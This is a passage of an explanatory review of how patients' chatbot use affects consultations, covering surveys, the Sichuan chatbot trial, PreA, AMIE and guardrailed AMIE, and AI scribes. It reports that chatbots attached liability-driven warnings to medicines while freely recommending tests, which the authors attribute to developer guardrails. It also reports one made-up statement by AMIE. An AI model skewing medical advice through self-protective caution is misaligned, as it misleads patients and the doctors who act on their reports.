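In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the American Academy of Family Physicians accepts chatbots for low-stakes tasks such as translating medical jargon, summarizing test results, brainstorming possible causes and preparing questions for a visit. Most of these are safer than triage because a clinician has already seen the patient or soon will. Brainstorming causes is the exception, because a patient may act on the list without showing it to anyone.

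## What happens in the consultation when a patient brings chatbot information?

Patients who ask a chatbot before seeing a clinician often bring its answers to the consultation, but many do not say where they got them. A clinician who does not know that a patient used a chatbot cannot check its advice.

Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports that 42% of patients frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments. Among doctors and nurses, 60% said patients frequently or very frequently arrive having researched their health with AI. The clinicians' question is broader, since a patient can do the research but not mention it. The 42% looks too high for patients in general, because most US polls find that a smaller share of adults use chatbots for health at all. It probably describes people who already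 use AI. Wolters Kluwer gives no sample size or dates with these figures, and it sells UpToDate, a reference tool that clinicians can use to check what patients bring.

Physicians in Saudi Arabia reported less of this. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 of them through social media and messaging apps. A third had not met a patient who used AI for health information in the past six months. Of the 262 who had, 21% said patients presented such information frequently or always.

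### Advice without its source

Zocdoc, a medical booking company, commissioned a survey of 1,186 US adults and 1,000 healthcare providers in February 2026. It found that 23% of patients had hidden their AI use from a provider and another 24% would do so. It is unclear whether the 23% is a share of all patients or only of those who use AI. Only 26% of patients said they had asked AI a health question, so if the 23% covers all patients, nearly nine in ten of these users have hidden it. If it covers only users, about 6% of all patients have.

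The highest figure comes from Poland, where Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults, mostly through Instagram. When asked whether they had told a doctor, 82.5% of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit answered no, and 11.9% answered yes. But the 82.5% doesn't measure how often patients hide AI use during consultations, because the survey never confirmed that a visit took place, and 144 of the 519 had at some point skipped one because of what AI told them. The sample was also much younger than the Polish population, and two of the three researchers work for LUX MED, a healthcare company, although they recruited respondents independently of it.

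Among those who answered no, 88% gave fear of a negative reaction as a reason, 73% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority, and 30% said the doctor hadn't asked. Respondents picked these reasons from a list, but similar ones came up in interviews. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients at a clinic in Türkiye. When one man showed his doctor what a chatbot had told him, the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said ChatGPT should examine him. Another patient's doctor reacted well and said he used such tools himself.

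Clinicians may not realize how patients perceive their response to chatbot information. Zocdoc found that 78% of providers want patients to disclose their AI use. But in Wolters Kluwer's survey, 39% of patients said their clinician had either not fully engaged with the information or not discussed it further, while only 13% of clinicians reported responding in a comparable way. The answer options differed slightly, and clinicians may report more patience in a questionnaire than they show when they are busy.

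Many patients pass on a chatbot's advice without saying where it came from. In the interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Chinese patients described presenting a chatbot's suggestions as their own thoughts or as tentative questions. This would explain how clinicians can encounter a lot of AI-generated information while most patients say they never mentioned AI. It also means a doctor may take a patient's account as a plain report of her symptoms when a chatbot's suggestions have already influenced it.

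### What changed when researchers offered patients a chatbot

Two randomized trials have tested what happens when patients use a chatbot around a real visit.

The smaller trial, *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026), assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT-4o before their first visit, after it or not at all. The main outcome was decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure people feel about a choice and how informed and supported they feel in making it. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups immediately after the visit or three months later, and patients' understanding of the diagnosis and satisfaction with the visit were also similar.

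Decisional conflict was low in every group, so the chatbot had little room to reduce it. With about 40 patients per group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. Nearly all participants were new to medical chatbots, and the answers they got were written at the level of the last two years of high school. It is reassuring that using the chatbot did not leave patients measurably more confused or torn, but the result does not show whether their doctors acted differently.

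The larger trial, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), did track what doctors did. It took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Patients who booked an appointment online were randomly assigned to receive either a link to a medical chatbot built on a general-purpose language model or no link. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits, with both groups of patients seeing the same doctors. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%.

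These changes match the advice in the conversation logs. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines but recommended tests freely.

| Subject | Mentions with a warning | Mentions recommending it without a warning | Change in share of visits, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% | −2.2 |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% | −1.5 |
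| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% | +2.7 |

The chatbot also raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while 58.2% of the replies did. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to guardrails that protect developers from liability, because a company faces more legal risk from recommending a harmful drug than an unnecessary test. They put the patients' first messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests much more freely than medicines. The strength of the warnings varied a lot between models, and they take this as evidence that developers' choices matter more than the medical facts. That is plausible, but some of the variation came from how they classified the replies, and a warning about antibiotics is often just good advice. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*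 (Chen, 2025), describes a study of whether a model improves the quality of care and doesn't mention advice that favors tests. The evidence for the effects on prescriptions and tests is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanation.

Only 17% of patients who got the link used the chatbot. If the offer affected only those patients, using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by 27 percentage points and increased testing by 16. These effects are very large given that patients sent little more than one message on average, so the smaller figures for the offer itself are safer to quote.

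It is unclear whether patients were better off. Doctors in China overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been appropriate. Total spending did not change significantly. Patients who got the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though this result was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they valued what patients learn elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. So a willingness to listen, which most people would want in a doctor, also lets a chatbot's advice influence what the doctor prescribes. This can happen without the doctor using a model, so a model could still influence treatment at a hospital that bans its staff from consulting one about it.

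### Better questions and rival opinions

Clinicians and patients agree that some patients arrive better prepared. In Zocdoc's survey, 77% of providers reported more thoughtful questions from patients. Doctors in the Sichuan trial who saw patients with chatbot access found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. The Turkish cancer patients used chatbots to understand their pathology reports, then spent their short appointments discussing their own situation instead of basic terms. But one woman who uploaded her biopsy report learned from the chatbot that she had cancer before she had seen anyone about the results.

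Some chatbots do this preparation better than others. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), run by Google, compared a plain chatbot with versions designed to gather the patient's concerns and turn them into a short list of questions. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among people who answered a survey, 74% felt prepared for their visit after using the structured versions, compared with 57% after the plain one. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether either kind is better than writing a list on paper. The patients' ratings also had no significant correlation with those of clinicians who reviewed the conversations, which suggests that patients are poor judges of how well prepared they are.

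Chatbot information can help a patient ask a question that changes the treatment. One of the Chinese interviewees had a flare-up of gum disease at night and learned from a chatbot that irrigation might relieve it. When the dentist recommended pulling the tooth the next day, the patient, who was afraid of extraction, asked about irrigation, and the dentist agreed to try it. This is roughly what advocates of shared decision-making hope for. The patient already had a preference but needed to know of an alternative to express it. The study doesn't report whether irrigation saved the tooth.

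Other requests are harder to handle. About half of the Polish respondents who used AI for health had asked for additional tests after using it, and just over a third had asked for a second opinion. For *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from 311 psychiatrists in South Korea. Some described patients who requested particular drugs because a chatbot had recommended them. Others described patients who checked the psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot or compared its replies with their therapist's. One psychiatrist, however, admired a patient who made good use of the limited time by summarizing their chatbot conversations for each appointment and asking for an opinion on them.

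These cases differ partly in what the patient wants from the doctor. A patient who brings a summary is asking the doctor to assess the chatbot's advice, while one who brings a diagnosis may be using it to check the doctor's own judgment.

### Time spent on corrections

Correcting a patient's wrong idea takes time. Among the 262 Saudi physicians who had met patients using AI, 79% said they spent more time with these patients and 66% said patients' AI use made their clinical decisions more challenging. In Zocdoc's survey, 83% of providers had corrected misinformation from AI during a visit and 63% said AI use lengthened appointments.

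For *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and six staff who handle complaints. A cardiologist said that more and more patients arrive with recommendations from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. He tries to stay open-minded and goes through the evidence with them, but sometimes spends longer explaining why the advice doesn't suit them than discussing the treatment. Another doctor in the study sees 50 patients in a morning.

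All of these are doctors' impressions. The Saudi questionnaire asked physicians whether they agreed that they spent more time, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Doctors probably also remember long arguments better than visits that were shorter because the patient already understood the basics. Timing the visits would be more reliable, and the registration of the Sichuan trial listed visit length among its main outcomes.

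### Trust gained and lost

Patients can trust a doctor more when a chatbot gives the same explanation. One of the Chinese interviewees had persistent stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. The chatbot and the doctor both attributed the pain to the patient's recent diet, which made the doctor's diagnosis easier to accept. Others used a chatbot after the visit to work out why a busy doctor had recommended a drug or a test, which made some of them less inclined to suspect that the treatment was unnecessary.

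In the same study's survey of 546 people, those who saw more agreement between AI and their doctors also trusted doctors more. People who already trust doctors may notice agreement more readily, so this doesn't establish that agreement caused the trust. The AI conversation and the doctor's visit also didn't have to be about the same illness.

Agreement between the chatbot and the doctor can also mislead. If Helen leaves the same detail out of both conversations, both may reach the same wrong diagnosis, and she will be more confident in it than if she had heard it from only one of them.

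When a chatbot and a doctor disagree, the patient may blame the doctor. One of the Korean psychiatrists described a patient who was angry at the attending psychiatrist and no longer trusted them because a chatbot had given a different diagnosis. The attending psychiatrist turned out to be right. The patient had told the chatbot only about the symptoms they acknowledged.

In one case from the Chinese interviews, a chatbot suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles, but the first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. After the examination found nothing wrong and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, the patient trusted the first doctor less. This may have been unfair, because checking the breast could have been sensible even if shingles was the more likely cause.

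The Sichuan trial's results were less favorable than those of the survey of 546 people. Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction, less smooth communication and less intention to follow the doctor's advice. Random assignment makes this better evidence in principle, but only 13% of patients answered the trial's survey, the response rate was lower in the chatbot group, and several of the differences were estimated imprecisely. The hospital's records also show no material change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests, so patients may have liked the visit less but still followed the doctor's recommendations.

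The cancer patients in Türkiye still considered the doctor a more important source than the chatbot. Several felt relieved when a chatbot explained a result, but the relief lasted only if an oncologist confirmed the explanation. The interviewer was an oncologist who treated some of the patients, which may have made them less willing to criticize doctors.

### Can a patient's chatbot anchor the doctor?

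Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first idea one hears and adjust too little afterward. If Helen opens with "I think it's asthma", her doctor may ask about wheezing, pollen and childhood chest problems before asking about her heart. Each question is reasonable, but the answers will mostly be evidence for or against asthma.

The chatbot can also influence the doctor without anyone naming a diagnosis. After reading about asthma, Helen may mention a cough she had barely noticed and leave out her ankles, which seem to have nothing to do with breathing. The doctor then hears a story that fits asthma and seems to reach the diagnosis independently. If Helen hides her use of the chatbot, the doctor has no reason to suspect that it affected which symptoms she reported. If the doctor types her story into a decision-support tool, the tool's answer may match the chatbot's only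 because both received the same selection of facts.

Campos, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, point out that automation bias may affect patients as well as clinicians. If so, a chatbot answer that a patient trusted too readily at home could become an anchor in the consultation. One author describes treating his father's severe rash with help from several chatbots while they waited months for a dermatologist. He compared the answers and checked them with medical professionals by email. The rash had mostly cleared by the appointment, which was a good outcome but left the dermatologist with much less to examine.

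None of the trials, surveys and interviews described here tested anchoring directly. The Sichuan trial comes closest, because it shows that what patients read beforehand changes what doctors do. But it measured prescriptions and tests, not diagnostic accuracy, and the doctors may have agreed to patients' requests without changing their minds about the illness. Researchers could test anchoring directly by giving doctors the same written case with a wrong chatbot diagnosis from the patient, a correct one or none, then comparing the doctors' diagnoses. Another group could be told that the wrong diagnosis was the patient's own idea, which would show whether knowing it came from a chatbot helps doctors discount it.

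Doctors can avoid anchoring. The Korean psychiatrist kept to the correct diagnosis despite the patient's anger. But a doctor determined not to be influenced may ignore a good suggestion because a chatbot made it, which is underreliance.

### Two replies to Helen

Almalki and AlMubarak cite an earlier review of how doctors respond to patients who have read about their illness online. Doctors who approved of this tended to discuss the information and combine it with their own expertise, while those who disliked it became defensive and discouraged patients from searching.

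Suppose she says, "I asked a chatbot about my breathing, and it said it could be asthma."

"You shouldn't ask those things," the doctor answers. "Leave the diagnosis to me." Helen apologizes and says no more about it. The doctor may still diagnose her correctly, but doesn't find out what she typed or what else the chatbot told her, and she will probably keep quiet next time.

A more useful reply might be, "Lots of people ask them now, and I'd like to hear what it said. First, tell me in your own words what's been happening." Helen describes the stairs. The doctor asks about any other changes, even ones that seem unrelated, and she mentions her ankles. "Did you tell the chatbot about that?" She didn't. "Then it was missing something important," the doctor says. "Asthma is possible, but swollen ankles make me want to check your heart. I don't know yet which it is. Are you taking anything besides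 your blood pressure tablets?" Helen remembers the ibuprofen.

The dialogue is invented, but most of its steps come from published advice or experience. Alemdar and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask about chatbot use without judgment. Asking what Helen told the chatbot addresses the problem in the Korean case, where the patient had described only some symptoms. In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, one doctor said physicians don't need to win arguments with patients, and another described telling patients frankly what she knew, what she didn't know and what the risks were. Hearing Helen's own account first is a precaution against anchoring, similar to Ferreira and colleagues' recommendation that doctors observe the patient before they consult a model.

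The evidence for this advice is limited. The suggestion to ask without judgment comes from a study of 20 patients, and the two Chinese doctors were talking about communication in general. The useful reply also takes longer than the dismissive one, which matters to a doctor with 50 patients to see before lunch. It might save time later if it spares the patient an inhaler that doesn't work and a second appointment.

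The reply also depends on Helen mentioning the chatbot. Her doctor could ask every patient whether they have looked anything up or asked a chatbot, in the same tone as a question about allergies. That would help patients who kept quiet because nobody asked. In the Polish survey, though, far more patients kept quiet because they feared the doctor's reaction. They may still answer no until they have seen a doctor react well.

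## What happens when a chatbot takes the history before the visit?

When a clinic supplies the chatbot, the doctor can read what the patient told it, which is rarely possible when patients use their own chatbots. Studies suggest that these clinic-supplied chatbots collect useful histories and can shorten visits, but none was designed to test what doctors do when the chatbot's report is wrong. The main studies cover PreA, tested in Chinese hospitals, and two versions of Google's AMIE, one tested with patients in Boston and the other with actors.

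### PreA in two Chinese hospitals

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist, who has no referral letter. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describe a chatbot that does some of the work of a primary care doctor. It runs on a small OpenAI model, which they call GPT-4.0 mini.

A patient in the waiting room answers PreA's questions on a phone, by voice or text. After about nine exchanges, which take three and a half minutes, PreA offers one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. It also writes a report for the specialist that contains the history, the possible diagnoses, suggested tests and recommended treatments. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation and makes all the decisions. The researchers showed the report on the phone to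 stop doctors from copying it into their notes.

Between February and April 2025, researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, with help from staff, or not at all. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients from 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
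| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Report's value for coordinating care, rated by specialists from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Help from staff made no significant difference, so a hospital could probably run PreA without that help. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and 4 seconds reading the control group's. After subtracting the extra reading time, PreA saved a little over a minute per patient, which is a lot in a clinic where the whole consultation lasts four minutes.

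The control group's report listed only the patient's age and sex, so the specialists' ratings mostly show that a history is more useful than almost no information. A paper questionnaire might have provided some of the same benefit. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could tell from the report, which may have affected both the ratings and the pace of the visit. The trial also didn't follow patients to find out whether the shorter consultations led to worse care.

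Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers matched the doctors instead of assigning them at random, and faster doctors may have been more willing to take part.

Patients liked these visits better, whereas in the Sichuan trial patients who had access to a chatbot were less satisfied. One possible reason is that PreA's report went to the specialist, while in Sichuan the patient had to bring up the chatbot's advice. But the Sichuan survey had a very low response rate, so the results may not conflict.

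Tao and colleagues also trained PreA on recordings of 515 real primary care consultations, which made it worse. In simulated cases, experts rated its diagnoses 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the version without this training. The retrained version failed to give a diagnosis in 30% of cases and picked up some of the clinicians' unfriendly tone. It also skipped questions that guidelines recommend, apparently because it had learned shortcuts from rushed doctors.

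### Why similar notes don't rule out automation bias

Specialists might simply adopt PreA's conclusions, so the researchers looked for signs of this in the clinical notes. They used two-thirds of a set of 576 notes from visits with PreA and 300 from visits without it to train a program to tell the two kinds apart. The program did no better than chance on the remaining notes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.57 out of 1. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

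It is decent evidence that doctors did not copy the text. But the phone had already made copying difficult, and a doctor can accept a diagnosis and write it in her own words.

The bigger problem is that automation bias is visible only when the advice is wrong. If PreA correctly suggests pneumonia, a specialist who trusts it blindly will write much the same note as one who works out the diagnosis alone. Suppose 5 in 100 reports are wrong (an invented figure) and specialists follow every report. The other 95 notes would look just as they would have without PreA, and a program searching for a general difference between the groups would probably miss the 5 wrong ones.

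A second comparison divided the notes into five areas and also found no significant differences. But for diagnoses, tests and treatments, it compared only how many the doctor had recorded, so ordering an unnecessary test in place of a necessary one would not have changed the count.

Many notes were also incomplete. PreA's report matched the specialist's note on the diagnosis in 67% of cases, and the two differed on each of history, diagnosis and tests in only 3% to 6%. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. Where comparison was possible, specialists agreed with PreA more than 90% of the time. They would agree this often if PreA was usually right, or if they usually deferred to it. The trial had no independent record of the correct diagnosis that could separate these explanations.

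Experts who didn't know the source rated PreA's reports well above the specialists' notes, with average diagnosis scores of 4.49 and 2.49. But the comparison included blank notes and excluded cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed, where at least one of them may have been wrong.

To find out what happens when a report is wrong, researchers need cases with known errors, such as those planted in experiments. The 15 seconds that specialists spent on each report give some reason for concern, because that is enough time to read a short list of diagnoses but hardly enough to check it against the history.

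### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google built on its Gemini models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025.

Patients with an urgent care appointment typed their answers to the chatbot AMIE on a computer up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the main complaint, asked follow-up questions to narrow down the possible causes, summarized the patient's answers and invited corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor and, if asked, possible next steps. A supervising physician watched every chat live over a video call, then talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

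The doctor who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses, and made the decisions. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers used it only to evaluate the system and did not show it to doctors or patients.

The March 2026 preprint and the version published in *The Lancet* in October describe the same study, although the preprint reports on 100 patients and the *Lancet* version covers 98. All 100 completed the chat, but two did not attend the appointment, so the preprint also bases its main analysis on 98. One of the two was outside Massachusetts, and state law prevented the remote visit. The other had recovered. Neither was harmed by missing the appointment.

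The versions also seem to differ on how often supervisors had to add something. The preprint describes three occasions, when one supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), an account of the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. It may count the supervisors' remarks more broadly, since both accounts report that no supervisor had to stop a chat.

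A supervisor could stop a chat because of a risk of self-harm or harm to others, severe distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The study excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Even so, two patients turned out during the chat to have an excluded problem, because the reason recorded for the visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A clinic that plans to offer a chatbot only for simple complaints would face the same difficulty.

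Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned possible emergencies, and the study could not test how well AMIE recognizes a real one. The study's safety results also come from using AMIE with a doctor watching the screen. That arrangement would be impractical for most clinics, because it would take far more of doctors' time than seeing a prepared patient is likely to save.

### How good were AMIE's diagnoses?

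Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, among its first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among its first three in 73 (about 75%), and first in 55 (56%). These are good results for a system that could not examine patients or read their records, but a doctor who relied on the top suggestion alone would have been wrong in 43 cases (44%).

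The accuracy figures may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the study often relied on the judgment of the doctor who had seen the patient. Most of those doctors had probably read AMIE's list first. If the list had persuaded a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis and the patient then got better without treatment, the study could have counted AMIE as correct. Accuracy was also high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, so such errors probably don't explain most of the result.

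Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinic's doctors scored better on practicality and cost. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this partly to AMIE's lack of context, since a system that can't examine a patient has to consider and investigate more possibilities.

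The clinic's doctors had access to AMIE's transcript, so the comparison is closer to one between AMIE alone and a doctor with AMIE's help. Google has since developed a version that holds video consultations. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes this version but reports only simulated visits.

The clinic's doctors mostly liked the system. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the visit. In the other 44, doctors rated the material helpful for preparing 33 times and somewhat harmful once. In interviews, doctors said their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Some complained that the transcript arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation,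 so they had to review the same patient twice.

Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half felt the system was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

The study's main weakness is that every patient used AMIE. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether AMIE made visits shorter, diagnoses more accurate or patients better prepared. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is therefore stronger than the design can support. The evidence on relationships comes from interviews and surveys of people who agreed to try the system and knew that a doctor was watching.

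Google's role is another reason for caution. Its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google and may own its stock. The hospital's doctors supervised the chats and rated the results, which is some protection, but several of them were on the research team. A better test may come from the randomized study with Included Health, a remote care provider, that Google announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026).

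### A version that withholds its opinion

The Boston patients saw possible diagnoses before their own doctor reviewed them. An earlier version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, withholds possible diagnoses from patients until a doctor approves them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this asynchronous oversight, because the doctor reviews the case after the chat instead of watching it live.

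One part of g-AMIE interviews the patient, and another checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. If the checker finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities. At the end of the interview, g-AMIE summarizes the history, asks the patient to correct it and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

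The overseeing doctor then opens a page that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit. It shows the transcript, a draft note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The doctor can edit any part of the drafts, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the doctor approves it.

In the trial, actors played out 60 invented cases by text. Each actor consulted an early-career primary care doctor, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and g-AMIE. All three were barred from giving advice. More experienced doctors reviewed the drafts without being told who had produced them.

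g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although another AI system did this scoring. The overseeing doctors accepted 93% of its draft messages, with or without edits. They spent about 40% less time on each case than doctors had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study.

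The trial's conditions favored the chatbot. The clinicians had no training in this unusual task, and doctors normally discuss a diagnosis while taking a history. They also had to work by text and could not examine anyone. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

More surprisingly, the overseeing doctors did little to improve the diagnoses. Independent doctors judged that the overseers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in about 4 of the 60 cases (7%) and worse in about 13 (22%). Emanuel and his co-authors would predict this when a doctor reviews a model that is usually right. But many edits only shortened the notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis, and Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the raters' standards for good notes don't suit notes written with AI. A separate review of the edits also found that the overseers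 consistently corrected g-AMIE's false statements.

The overseers found the work demanding. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and some overseers wanted to contact the patient directly when something was unclear. Independent doctors approved of the overseer's final decision in half of g-AMIE's cases. That rate was higher than for either group of clinicians, but it is low given that the overseer is supposed to be the safeguard.

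### What counts as individual advice?

The arrangement depends on recognizing what counts as advice. Vedadi and colleagues define advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient's needs, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a lifestyle change.

This definition of advice can be hard to apply. When three raters labeled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed 80% of the time, and their disagreements often depended on context. In the trial, a single rater judged each conversation. By these ratings, g-AMIE avoided giving advice in 90% of cases, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 92%, and the doctors in 72%. None of g-AMIE's lapses were definite, so its success rate depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

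In one borderline case, a patient gave a blood pressure reading and g-AMIE replied that a more detailed log would be helpful. This could be a request for information or a recommendation to monitor blood pressure at home. In another, a patient who had miscarried asked what "complete mole" meant in her pathology report. The nurse practitioner explained that it was an abnormal pregnancy that could be associated with cancer, and that a specialist should be monitoring her hormone level. The explanation was general at first, but it was about her own result and ended with what should happen next.

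A chatbot's questions can also reveal a possible diagnosis that it hasn't stated. If it asks Helen whether she wakes up breathless at night or needs extra pillows, she may guess that it is checking for a heart problem.

A stricter rule would catch more of these cases but could be dangerous. Read literally, the definition covers telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, because that is a recommendation based on the patient's symptoms. Few doctors would want a chatbot to hold that message until someone had time to approve it. A clinic would need an exception for emergencies, and the chatbot would then have to decide which patients it applied to.

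### Is a list of likely diagnoses clerical help?

The three systems differ in who sees a diagnosis before a doctor has made one.

| System | What the patient sees before a doctor decides | What the clinician receives | What the clinician does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreA | One to three possible diagnoses | History, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatments | Sees the patient and decides |
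| AMIE in Boston | Possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps | Transcript and summary with possible diagnoses | Sees the patient and decides |
| Guardrailed AMIE | No diagnosis or plan | Transcript, draft diagnosis and plan, draft message | Edits and approves the drafts, or asks for a follow-up consultation |

The list could be called clerical because doctors have long received such suggestions. A GP's referral letter often names a suspected condition, and the specialist still makes the decision. But the GP has usually examined the patient and is accountable for the letter, whereas PreA has only asked questions for three and a half minutes.

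Doctors also seem to use these lists for more than administration. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, while 56 named its history-taking. As the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out, the trial therefore tested more than history-taking, and it can't show how much of the saved time came from the suggestions. In Boston, doctors said in 57% of the 44 surveys that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. The question covered the whole chat, not just the list, and the changes may have been improvements. Still, a tool that changes what doctors do this often does more than clerical work, and AMIE's supervisors warned about anchoring and overreliance.

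The history would not be neutral even without the list. AMIE's questions depend on the diagnoses it is considering, as a doctor's do, so its transcript can favor asthma without naming it. Helen's own account can do the same after she has read about asthma.

A long, careful interview does not always prevent this. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal reasoning and found that it became more confident as a chat went on, whether or not it was right. Chats that ended with the correct diagnosis tended to be on the right track from the first exchange and improved with more questions, while the others did not improve.

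The list may therefore be worth showing to the doctor. If doctors can see that AMIE listed asthma as a likely diagnosis, they have a reason to ask about anything its questions left out. Otherwise, they have to work out what is missing from the patient's answers alone. None of the three studies compared histories with and without a list.

Guardrailed AMIE has the strictest limits on what patients see, but it relies most on the reviewing doctor, who gets a finished diagnosis, plan and message and can approve all three without speaking to the patient. PreA's specialists and the Boston doctors still met their patients, so they had a chance to notice anything the chatbot had missed.

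## How safe are notes, summaries and draft replies written by a model?

Ambient scribes seem to make clinicians' work less exhausting, and they save some clinicians a little time. But when doctors at one US health system checked their scribe's drafts, about one in 20 contained an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if nobody had corrected it. It is unclear how many such errors clinicians miss when they review notes, drafted replies and summaries of medical records.

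Nearly all proposals to limit language models allow them to write notes, summaries and draft replies, on the assumption that a clinician reads the text before anyone relies on it. Clinicians have also adopted AI scribes quickly. According to Medical Economics (2026), 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco health system use them in daily practice.

### What clinicians gain

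Two randomized trials published in *NEJM AI* give the best evidence of the benefits. The larger, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), ran for two months from November 2024 and assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe.

| Change compared with no scribe | DAX Copilot (95% confidence interval) | Nabla (95% confidence interval) |
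| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Task load, from 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

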